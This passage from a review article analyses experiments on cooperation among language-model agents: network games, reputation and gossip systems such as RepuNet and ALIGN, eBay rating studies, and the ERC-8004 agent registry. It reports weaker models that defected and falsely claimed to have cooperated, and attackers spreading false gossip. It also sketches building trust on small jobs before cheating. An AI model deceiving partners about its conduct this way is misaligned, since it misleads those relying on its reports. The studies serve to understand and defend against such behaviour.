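| Lattice, links reshuffled every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Network with hubs, links reshuffled every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

On the fixed networks, the agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the students. The hubs again made little difference. But the prompts, like the students' screens, adjusted each neighbour's earnings for its number of links, so the agents couldn't see a hub's large total. We don't know whether they would have copied a hub if they had seen its total.

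People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed links than with reshuffled ones on both networks. With fixed links, the agents cooperated 5 points more on the lattice but 5 points less on the network with hubs, so keeping the same neighbours did not consistently increase their cooperation. Most conditions were run only once, although 20 repetitions on each fixed network gave similar results.

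The agents on the lattice also varied much less than the students in how often they cooperated. If every agent independently cooperated with a probability of 29% in each of 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. The actual figure was 6.9, so the agents were close to interchangeable, which is unsurprising because they all ran the same model with nearly the same prompt. Qwen3 agents also varied less than people, and changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did not close the gap. On the fixed network with hubs, the agents varied about as much as people, perhaps because agents with 2 neighbours and agents with 16 remained in different situations throughout the game.

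By Russell and colleagues' analysis, partner choice would do little for agents as uniform as those on the lattice.

The agents also followed different rules from people. After a cooperative move on the fixed lattice, an agent's chance of cooperating again differed by an average of 39 percentage points from that of a student with a similar share of cooperating neighbours. In most conditions the agents responded to their neighbours, often more strongly than the students did.

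Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced some of the agents with players that chose at random. Average cooperation on the lattice followed the human average most closely, round by round, when 60% of the players were random. A population can thus match the human average even if most of its members choose at random, so a matching average is weak evidence that a model decides as people do.

### Reacting to neighbours and copying them

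The agents in these trials read what their neighbours did and then choose a move. They could imitate whoever earned the most, but they don't have to. If they only react to their neighbours' moves, the shape of the network may have little effect.

Suppose an agent cooperates with a probability of 10% if none of its neighbours cooperated in the last round, and that this rises in a straight line to 70% if all of them did. If everyone cooperates with probability x, the probability in the next round is

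0.1 + 0.6x,

which equals x when x is 25%. Cooperation settles at this level on a lattice, a small-world network or a star, because each agent responds to the share of its neighbours that cooperate and not to their number or position.

The influence of a single agent also fades quickly. If one of an agent's four neighbours switches from always cooperating to always defecting, the agent's chance of cooperating falls by 0.6/4, or 15 percentage points. For the next agent along, the effect is only 15% of that, or about 2 points. A shortcut to a defector would therefore affect the agent at the other end but hardly anyone beyond it. In the earlier ring example, where agents copied their neighbours, such a shortcut started a new patch of defectors.

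Network shape matters more when agents copy their neighbours, for two reasons. An agent that copies adopts a neighbour's entire strategy, so the influence doesn't weaken as it passes from agent to agent. It also chooses whom to copy by payoff, and a neighbour's payoff depends on that neighbour's own partners. Clusters, hubs and shortcuts change these payoffs and therefore which strategy spreads.

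Network shape can still matter among agents that only react, for example if they respond abruptly. If agents defect as soon as one neighbour has defected, a single defection eventually spreads to the whole network. On a ring of 1,000 agents with four neighbours each, this takes about 250 rounds, but links between distant agents could reduce it to a handful of rounds.

The network's shape also matters if agents differ in how willing they are to cooperate. Suppose the hub of a star has a 40% chance of cooperating when none of its neighbours do, instead of 10%, while the leaves follow the original rule. The leaves then cooperate 53% of the time instead of 25%, because the hub is their only neighbour.

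In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) found that the personalities of the hubs, the agents with the most connections, strongly affected cooperation. Qiu ran the agents on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model, and prompted each one with a Myers-Briggs personality type. In games between pairs, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. On a scale-free network of 50 agents, changing the personalities of the hubs, fewer than 10% of the population, raised cooperation from 28% to 67%. Agents didn't copy each other's strategies in this trial, and hubs play many games per round, so some of the increase may simply reflect the hubs' own moves.

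### Populations in which strategies are copied

In other trials, a program copies strategies between language-model agents. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) studied 50 GPT-4o agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma on several networks. Each agent's strategy was a written instruction in English, French or Hindi, and the instructions evolved through replication and mutation over 100 generations.

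Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks and varied between extremes on the star and on the complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else. More cooperative agents tended to have higher fitness on most of the other networks, but not on these two. In the mathematical models, selection can never favour cooperation on the star or the complete network under death-birth updating. The findings may be related, although agents in a repeated game can also retaliate, which the models don't allow.

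The language of the instructions also affected behaviour. Populations with French instructions were the most volatile, those with Hindi instructions drifted towards defection, and those with English instructions kept a balanced mix of strategies. The mathematical models have no such effect, because their strategies are not expressed in words.

De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, combined copying with advice from a language model. Each of their 40 agents had a propensity to cooperate, between 0 and 1, which the program adjusted after every round towards a weighted mix of three targets:

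- **Imitation (40%):** the average propensity of the agent's neighbours, which counts for more if they earned more than the agent.
- **Own payoff (35%):** a value that rises with the agent's payoff per link.
- **Advice (25%):** the move that Llama 3.3 70B recommends, to the extent that the agent trusts it.

In round 30, the program set the propensity of six randomly chosen agents to zero. Just before this, about 68% of agents cooperated on each of the three networks: small-world, random and scale-free. In the last ten of the 50 rounds, 60% cooperated on the small-world network, 55% on the random network and 46% on the scale-free network. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that small-world networks are the most resilient, but this comparison used only one run per network. Across their ten runs on small-world networks, results typically differed from the average by about 6 percentage points. The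 gap between the small-world and random networks could therefore easily be chance, and even the larger gap between the small-world and scale-free networks needs more runs to confirm it.

Copying doesn't explain why cooperation survived in this study, because with imitation alone it fell to 11% on the small-world network. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a b/c of 7/3, or 2.33, under the formula for general prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent had six neighbours on average, so the b/c > k rule also suggests that cooperation should fail. When agents followed only the model's advice, cooperation ended at 60% over ten runs, compared with 61% under the full rule. The main difference was that the population kept fluctuating under the full rule but froze with advice alone.

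The second target also builds some cooperation into the rule. A defector whose neighbours all cooperate earns 5 per link and has a target of 92%, compared with 69% for a cooperator in the same position. The rule therefore pushes successful defectors towards cooperation, whereas reinforcing actions that had earned high payoffs would push them towards defection.

The choice of model mattered here too, even though the model's advice was only one of three influences. Cooperation ended at 60% with Llama and 57% with Hermes, but at 34% with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model. A smaller Qwen3 model had been the most cooperative of the nine that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested, so a model family's tendencies may not carry over to a different set-up.

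According to *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents that adopt strategies by pairwise imitation reproduce the cooperation dynamics of mathematical models. But these studies build imitation into their design, so they don't show that language models imitate successful neighbours on their own. Strategies might still spread this way among real agents if owners copied the prompts of the most profitable ones. The agents would then react to their partners from one trade to the next, while their owners copied prompts over weeks or months.

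### Do long-range links help or harm?

Qiu's study also varied long-range links directly, by comparing a regular network of 50 agents, each with four neighbours, to Watts–Strogatz networks rewired with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The mix of personalities was the same throughout. Cooperation was highest on the regular network, slightly lower at 0.1 and lower still at 0.5. This order was the same in games of 30, 50 and 100 rounds. Cooperation on scale-free networks was generally in between. Qiu also reports robustness tests with other models, network sizes and random seeds.

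Qiu concludes that shortcuts act as "vectors of exploitation". The heavily rewired network had many links on which one agent cooperated and the other defected, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that defection spread along the shortcuts.

The agents did not copy strategies, and they could choose a separate move for each neighbour based on their history together. If they responded gradually, as in the example above, rewiring would not change average cooperation as long as every agent kept the same number of neighbours, even if their personalities differed. An abrupt response could explain the decline. Watts–Strogatz rewiring also gives agents unequal numbers of neighbours, which could explain it too, because average cooperation then depends on which personalities have the most links.

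The set-up also limited how much shortcuts could help. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the equivalent b/c was 2.33, which is less than the number of neighbours each agent had (four). Paths were also short to begin with. On a ring of 50 agents with four neighbours each, the average path is about six links, and random wiring reduces it to about three. On a ring of 1,000 agents, it would fall from about 125 to five.

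*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) started only eight agents on small-world, scale-free and random networks and let them change their links during the game, so it can't isolate the effect of long-range links on a fixed network either.

A more informative experiment would place 1,000 agents on a ring, each with four neighbours, and set b/c to 6 so that the rule for fixed networks favours cooperation. Researchers would create shortcuts by swapping the ends of pairs of links, which leaves every agent with four neighbours. They would then make one agent defect in every round and record how the other agents' moves vary with their distance from it, both along the ring and across a shortcut.

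The researchers would run three versions of this experiment. In the first, agents would see only their neighbours' moves. In the second, they would also see their neighbours' payoffs. In the third, the program would copy the instructions of the best-paid neighbour. If agents react gradually, a shortcut from the defector should affect little more than the agent at its other end. If they copy successful neighbours, a second patch of defectors could form there, as on the simulated ring. A game of 50 rounds would take 50,000 model calls, less than twice as many as 50 rounds on the 625-node lattice. The researchers would need to repeat the game several times with more than one model.

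## Language-model agents with reputation and partner choice

In most of the trials on fixed networks, language-model agents saw little more than their neighbours' latest moves and could not leave a bad partner. Other researchers have given such agents records of past conduct, which can include written opinions as well as scores. Some have also let the agents choose partners. In some of these trials nearly all agents cooperated, but in others most defected.

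An early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), examined cooperation across generations of agents. The agents played a donor game, in which one agent can give something up to help another. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues point out that each model played only against copies of itself, and that agents learned only what their partner and its earlier partners had each done in their latest round. Later studies used longer records, written judgments and populations that mix several models.

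### Written reputations and changing links

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), built a system called RepuNet and tested it on populations of 20 agents. The agents start without any links, and their prompts describe ten as self-interested and ten as altruistic.

Each agent keeps a reputation entry for every agent it has met or heard about, and one for itself. An entry contains:

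- the agent's name and number
- the scenario, since an agent may be reliable in one kind of task but not in another
- the agent's role, such as investor
- a short description of its reputation in words
- a score from −1 to 1

No formula determines the reputation. A prompt asks the language model to consider the agent's trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence, and the model writes the description and rates the agent. After two agents meet, they go through these steps:

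1. Each agent revises its entry for the other, using the old entry and what has just happened. It also revises its entry for itself.
2. Each agent decides whether to form, keep or cut its link to the other. A link from A to B means that A is willing to deal with B again.
3. Each agent decides whether to gossip about the other and, if so, picks one listener from its network.
4. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unbelievable. It then revises its entry for the subject of the gossip and may cut its link to that agent.

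A listener can't form a link to an agent it hasn't met directly, so gossip can remove links but not create them.

Ren and colleagues used three scenarios. The first is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second, residents decide whether to join an energy-saving programme that helps the community but makes their own homes less comfortable. In the third, a trustee proposes how to share the returns on an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee can then keep or break its promise. All agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and each scenario had five runs. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds.

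| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The personalities in the prompts can't explain these differences. If all agents count equally, the ten altruists can account for at most 50 percentage points of the 93% cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time. Without reputation or gossip, the altruists could have cooperated at most 18% of the time.

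Gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points when agents already had reputation entries, and the margins of error were about as large. It seems to have helped more in the prisoner's dilemma when agents had no entries, but the margin of error there was 21 points. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without reputation, but their table shows 46%, 29% and 26%.

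The trial doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from partner choice. Agents without reputation entries had less information both for choosing partners and for deciding how to treat them. They also had no entry for themselves. Repeatedly prompting an agent to rate its own willingness to help could make it more cooperative whoever its partner is. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues would have needed a condition in which agents kept their entries but the program assigned their partners.

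Snapshots of the networks suggest that agents chose partners selectively. With RepuNet, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, and those with bad reputations became isolated. The snapshots come from one run per scenario. Ren and colleagues don't report clustering coefficients or path lengths, so we can't tell whether these were small-world networks.

### When gossip is mostly praise

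An automatic classifier rated about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario as positive. Ren and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, prefer to share good news. But 85% of agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so an agent that reported everything it saw would also have produced mostly praise. To tell whether the agents preferred good news, we would need to compare the share of bad acts that went unreported with the share of good acts that did.

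If many bad acts go unreported, gossip is a poor warning system, because silence about an agent could mean either that it is new or that its victims kept quiet. Suppose a defector in a population of 20 cheats five partners, and each victim tells one other agent at random. The chance that the defector's next partner has heard a warning is about 25%, or about 5% if only one victim in five tells anyone.

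Praise is more useful to agents that choose their partners than to agents with assigned partners. An agent that can choose needs to find only one good partner and can ignore anyone who hasn't been praised, much like the choosy donors in Roberts's simulations. If its partner is assigned, it needs information about that partner and can infer little from a lack of praise. But relying on praise makes it harder for honest newcomers to find partners, and defectors can praise one another.

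The positive tone may also be specific to the model. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents could comment publicly on how others had treated them. When a partner defected, about three quarters of the comments from reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were critical, whereas about three quarters of those from ordinary chat models were neutral. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which is a chat model.

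### Assigned partners with a visible history

Tewolde and colleagues obtained much less cooperation from reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told every agent to maximize its own total points. There were four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2.
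- **Public goods game:** three agents can each contribute 1 point to a pot, which grows by half.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers are the same, both agents earn that number. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Each agent therefore wants to go slightly lower than the other.
- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a trustee, and the trustee decides whether to share the returns.

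Tewolde and colleagues combined each game with four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested agent:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing each other and see their last three rounds. After each round, they are told, there is an 80% chance of another.
- **Reputation:** the rules are the same, but the program draws new partners at random in every round. An agent sees what its partner did in the last three rounds and how many points it earned. In a fuller version, it also sees what the partner's earlier partners had done before.
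- **Mediation:** agents can let a mediator choose their moves. For example, the mediator may cooperate if both agents delegate to it and defect if only one does, so neither can exploit the other by staying out.
- **Contract:** agents can agree on payments that depend on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that an agent receives 2 points from its partner whenever it cooperates. It then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does.

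The agents propose and vote on the mediators and contracts. The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
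| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the score is also the percentage of cooperative moves, because each one adds 1 point to the total. In the trust game, the two agents together earn 20 points if the investor invests and 8 if it doesn't, whatever the trustee does. A score of 67 therefore means that about two thirds of investors invested, but it doesn't measure how many trustees shared the returns.

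Reputation did worse than repetition in every game, and the fuller record did worse than the simple one. The second result is surprising because agents can use the fuller record to excuse a defection against a known defector. If unfair blame were the main reason for the low cooperation, the fuller record should have helped.

The fuller record also makes the prompt longer and more complicated, with matches listed inside other matches. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 54% when the fuller record covered two rounds, 36% when it covered three, and 41% when it covered four, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

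With the fuller record, cooperation also rose from 36% to 47% when the stated chance of another round fell from 80% to 70%. A good reputation is worth less to an agent that expects fewer rounds, so this suggests that the agents weren't carefully weighing the future benefits of a good record. However, each condition had only three repetitions, and cooperation was also higher than 36% when the chance was 90%.

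### How agents responded to good and bad records

Agents in the reputation condition cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Only agents in the first round have no history, so any decline in cooperation over time would produce the same difference, even if a good record did no harm. A fairer test would introduce new agents in later rounds and compare how often other agents cooperate with them and with established cooperators.

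Against a partner that had just defected, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time. They clearly responded to bad records, but they did not reliably reward good ones. The agents' explanations for their moves were consistent with this. In the reputation condition, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other agents, and none expressed the idea of returning good or bad treatment.

A self-interested agent then has little reason to keep a good record, as with the Q-learning agents that had public labels but random partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the reputation mechanism with a full record can support cooperation among rational agents, but defection by everyone is also an equilibrium.

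Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. With repetition, this switching raised the average score from 59 to 99, because models that did badly against conditional cooperators lost users. The calculation requires a payoff for each fixed combination of models, which a game with constantly changing partners doesn't provide, so we don't know whether such switching would make reputation work better.

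### Public gossip with assigned partners

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* achieved high cooperation without letting agents choose their partners. It introduces ALIGN, a framework that lets agents gossip in their own words. All agents pursue their own long-term interests. In the main game, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice.

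After each donor's move, the recipient sent a public message in a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. Future donors read these messages before deciding whom to help. In the control condition, agents could not gossip and knew only about their own encounters. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% |
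| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Gossip mattered far more in ALIGN than in RepuNet, probably because ALIGN's agents had no other way to learn about a stranger. RepuNet's agents could meet the same partners again and keep their own records of them. ALIGN's messages also reach everyone, so a single report can warn the whole population.

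In this game, a donor that refuses to give saves c now, but if others punish it, it loses b in the next round, when it is the recipient. If agents value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, cooperating is worthwhile when γb ≥ c. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be at least 0.2.

DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved largely as this condition predicts. It cooperated 100% of the time when γ was 0.99, 80% at 0.5, and never at 0.1. GPT-4o mini cooperated at least 99% of the time in all three cases, so its cooperation doesn't show that it understood the value of a good reputation. It may have just responded to the friendly messages. When agents knew which round would be the last, most reasoning models did not cooperate even with gossip, as theory predicts, but some chat models kept cooperating.

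Each agent decided only four times whether to help. The runs show that agents can start to cooperate based on public gossip, but not that they would keep cooperating for hundreds of rounds.

Another test replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had not agreed on what the digits meant. When agents knew that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models still cooperated less than they did with written gossip. Training already gives language models shared meanings for words like "generous" and "selfish", whereas the Q-learning agents had to learn what their labels meant.

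### Free riders and false gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also reports on adding hostile agents to the population, including a greedy agent that always defected and never gossiped. The other agents cooperated with it less as its encounters increased from 8 to 30, because its victims' messages accumulated. Since the program assigned partners, the others could refuse to help the greedy agent but could not avoid meeting it.

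In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized honest agents. With most of the eight models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. An agent can detect a lie when it reads a false accusation against itself or praise for an attacker that has cheated it.

These attackers were relatively easy to expose because they cheated everyone they met. An agent that cooperated until it was trusted would give others no such evidence before it cheated. If the record didn't include the size of each trade, the agent could build its reputation on small jobs. It could deliver 20 jobs at a cost of 0.1 each, or 2 in total, and then cheat on one worth 50. To prevent this, agents would have to consider how much a partner had at stake when it behaved well.

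RepuNet's agents trust gossip more when it comes from an agent with a good reputation. This protects them from known defectors, but it gives more influence to a liar that treats its partners well. Such an agent could damage a competitor's reputation without harming its own, unless listeners later checked its claims. Ren and colleagues did not test false gossip.

Agents can also lie about themselves. When *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* let donors report their own moves, the strongest reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which reduced their payoffs in the long run.

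### Why the results differ

The table compares the three set-ups, with figures for the prisoner's dilemma or the donation game.

| | RepuNet | ALIGN | CoopEval with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Random or chosen by reputation | Assigned, never the same twice | Assigned at random each round |
| Record | Opinions and scores | Public messages | Lists of moves and points |
| Instructions | Half self-interested, half altruistic | Self-interested | Self-interested |
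| Models in a population | One | One | Several |
| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 2.33 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 93% | 60% to 100% | 36% to 41% |

Partner choice may explain the gap between RepuNet and CoopEval, but none of the three studies measured how much it adds. The explanation is consistent with Roberts's simulations and the results for Q-learning agents, where choosing partners made reputation much more effective. However, partner choice is not necessary for high cooperation among language models, since ALIGN's agents cooperated at high rates without being able to choose their partners.

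The altruistic agents in RepuNet may have helped cooperation get started, but they weren't enough alone, since cooperation was 9% when the same agents had no reputation or gossip. ALIGN reached high cooperation without any altruists, but it had a higher benefit-to-cost ratio. Ren and colleagues would have to repeat their trial with 20 self-interested agents to show whether RepuNet depends on the altruists.

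There is better evidence that the form of the record matters. CoopEval's agents read a list of moves and have to judge a partner from it themselves, while the agents in RepuNet and ALIGN read and write explicit judgments. ALIGN's test with single digits supports this explanation, because the digits conveyed less of what agents had expressed in words.

Other parts of the prompt can also change models' behavior. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that a brief reminder to maximize the total payoff across all rounds made several small reasoning models more willing to return cooperation. The lack of such a reminder probably doesn't explain CoopEval's low figures, since its prompts already told agents to maximize their total points. In addition, Jung and colleagues used games with a fixed partner, where agents don't need a public record.

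The results may also depend on the generation of the models. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of CoopEval's games, while the newer models almost always defected. Ren and colleagues repeated their prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cooperation was 95% for both with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25%, respectively, without it. RepuNet's effect is therefore not specific to GPT-4o mini, but they did not test models as recent as GPT-5.2. Stronger reasoning doesn't seem to prevent cooperation, because the reasoning models in ALIGN cooperated 69% to 100% of the time when gossip made it worthwhile.

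CoopEval's mixed populations could also have reduced cooperation. If one model often defects, agents running on other models may come to trust everyone less. Agents that all run on the same model are also more likely to interpret a record in the same way. Real markets will probably contain many models, so CoopEval is closer to them in this respect.

A direct test of partner choice would keep the models, payoffs and instructions the same across four conditions. Agents would either choose their partners or have them assigned, and they would read either a list of moves or a written assessment. Agents that can choose should also be able to refuse a partner, because otherwise defectors can keep picking cooperators.

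The researchers would also need to report cooperation both per agent and per move. Suppose ten agents always cooperate and ten always defect. If everyone plays equally often, half of all moves are cooperative. If partner choice lets each cooperator play nine games for every one a defector plays, the share rises to 90%, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

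## Observation of online markets and deployed agents

The trials described so far used invented payoffs and ran for a limited number of rounds. Online markets provide a much longer record of strangers choosing partners by reputation, with real money at stake. On an auction site such as eBay, the buyer usually pays before the seller ships the goods. A seller defects by shipping nothing, or something worse than described. Buyers can check a seller's ratings before they bid.

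### An experiment on eBay

Sellers with good ratings also tend to have more experience, write better descriptions and perhaps stock better goods, so a simple comparison of sellers can overstate the effect of ratings. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, a co-author of the paper, had a score of more than 2,000 and only one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. A random device determined which lot of each pair he sold under his established name.

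In the 198 usable pairs, the dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new ones. Taking prices and unsold lots together, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the size of this premium is uncertain. Some of it may have come from the dealer's earlier customers, who bid more often on the established account's lots.

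The researchers then gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more pairs. Accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in price. The sample was small, but buyers may also have missed useful information in the ratings. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers with one earlier complaint.

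Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score beside the listing (positive ratings minus negative ones). A seller with 12 positive ratings and one negative had a score of 11, the same as a seller with 11 positive ratings and no negative ones. They cite Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying percentages in 2003. A warning in a seller's record can therefore have no effect if the summary hides it.

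We can't tell from this experiment whether the premium was large enough to deter cheating. A seller who keeps $15 and ships nothing makes as much as the premium adds over about a dozen sales. Whether cheating is profitable depends on how often a seller can do it before losing a strong reputation, which the experiment did not measure.

### Evidence from larger markets

Diekmann, Jann and colleagues (2014) analysed 14,627 mobile phone auctions and 339,517 DVD auctions in *Reputation Formation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Anonymous Online Markets*. Sellers with better reputations sold more and got higher prices. Negative ratings affected prices much more than positive ones did, according to *Trust and Reputation in the Digital World* (2017), a set of slides presenting these results. A data set this large can reveal effects that 35 pairs of postcards can't, but the researchers did not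 assign the ratings at random.

Leaving a rating takes time and mostly benefits other people, but the buyer and seller both left one after 61% of the phone sales and 79% of the DVD sales. Diekmann and colleagues attribute this largely to altruism and a wish to reward or punish the other party. Software agents that pursue only their own payoff would lack these motives. Their operators might have to require or reward feedback, much as the Q-learning agents needed extra help to learn to judge others.

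Jiao and Przepiorka (2021) combined 107 studies and confirmed that sellers with better reputations do better, but the size of the effect varied. The effect can be small even when a rating system works. *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (2023) argues that reputation matters less to buyers once the system has attracted and kept mostly trustworthy sellers. If 99% of unrated sellers are honest, a buyer has little reason to pay more for a good record. To measure how much honesty the ratings produce, we would need to compare the market with a similar one that has no ratings.

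Traders in most of these markets can also go to court. Przepiorka (2017) asks whether reputation can support cooperation without that protection. On Silk Road, an illegal drug market, better-rated sellers got higher prices and sold more often, according to *Trust and Reputation in the Digital World*. The same slides report that reputation alone was not enough on such markets, which also used escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. Agents whose owners are unknown or hard to sue may also need escrow.

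### Ratings that rise for everyone

Ratings are useful only if good and bad sellers receive different ones. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) show in *Reputation Inflation* that average ratings rose substantially in five online marketplaces. In an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas and Horton attribute at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards among raters rather than to better service.

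Raters feel pressure to give high scores because they don't want to harm the person they rate. If most sellers have five stars, a four-star rating will lose a seller business, so a mildly dissatisfied buyer gives five. This raises the average and makes four stars look even worse. Raters in the marketplace were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when that feedback became public.

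Lenient ratings can make a seller's record much less informative. If reliable sellers get a good rating after 98% of sales and unreliable sellers after 60%, a reliable seller is about 135 times as likely as an unreliable one to have ten good ratings in a row. If buyers become more lenient and unreliable sellers get good ratings after 90% of sales, a reliable seller is only about 2.3 times as likely to have that record.

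Buyers can compensate by looking at more ratings. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fitted a model to eBay data, and in that model 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This is fairly good news for customers of established sellers, but new sellers have no such history. The model also allows for missing ratings. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) had found that buyers are less likely to rate a seller after a bad experience.

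### A public registry for AI agents

The most thoroughly studied reputation system for deployed agents is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. The review *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes it from x402, a protocol that agents use to pay each other. ERC-8004 is supposed to help them decide whom to trust, and consists of three registries:

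- **Identity:** anyone can register an agent and link it to a file that describes its services.
- **Reputation:** any account can rate any agent, except that owners and authorised operators can't rate their own. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime".
- **Validation:** independent checkers can record whether an agent did its work properly.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all identity and reputation records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no working validation registry on any of the three. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) likewise covers only identity and reputation.

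| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
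| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders, so the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many are trading. Some platforms register agents in bulk. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

The ratings have no common scale. Some reviewers use 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function returns a simple average of whichever ratings the user selects. If an agent has four ratings of 80, a single rating of 130 raises its average to 90. If the registry capped ratings at 100, raising the average to 90 would take four new ratings of 100, which cost about one cent on Base.

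On eBay, only people who had completed a sale could rate each other. ERC-8004 doesn't require evidence of a transaction, and at least about 99% of the ratings on each blockchain include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind that x402 normally uses.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if they could trace the money in the reviewers' accounts to the same original source. Such reviewers could still be unrelated, because an exchange could be the first to fund many customers' accounts. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving similar scores with the same labels, which suggests automation. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged reviewers' ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

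The paper recommends replacing the average rating with the median. An attacker would need about 100 false ratings to control the median of an agent with 100 honest ones, but these would cost only 27 cents on Base. The median helps little unless false identities also become expensive, as the theory of cheap pseudonyms suggests. Requiring proof of payment would help more, but an owner could still send money between two of its own accounts and lose only the fees. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the influence of accounts with a common source of funds and making ratings cost more when more money depends on them.

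### Do agents use the scores?

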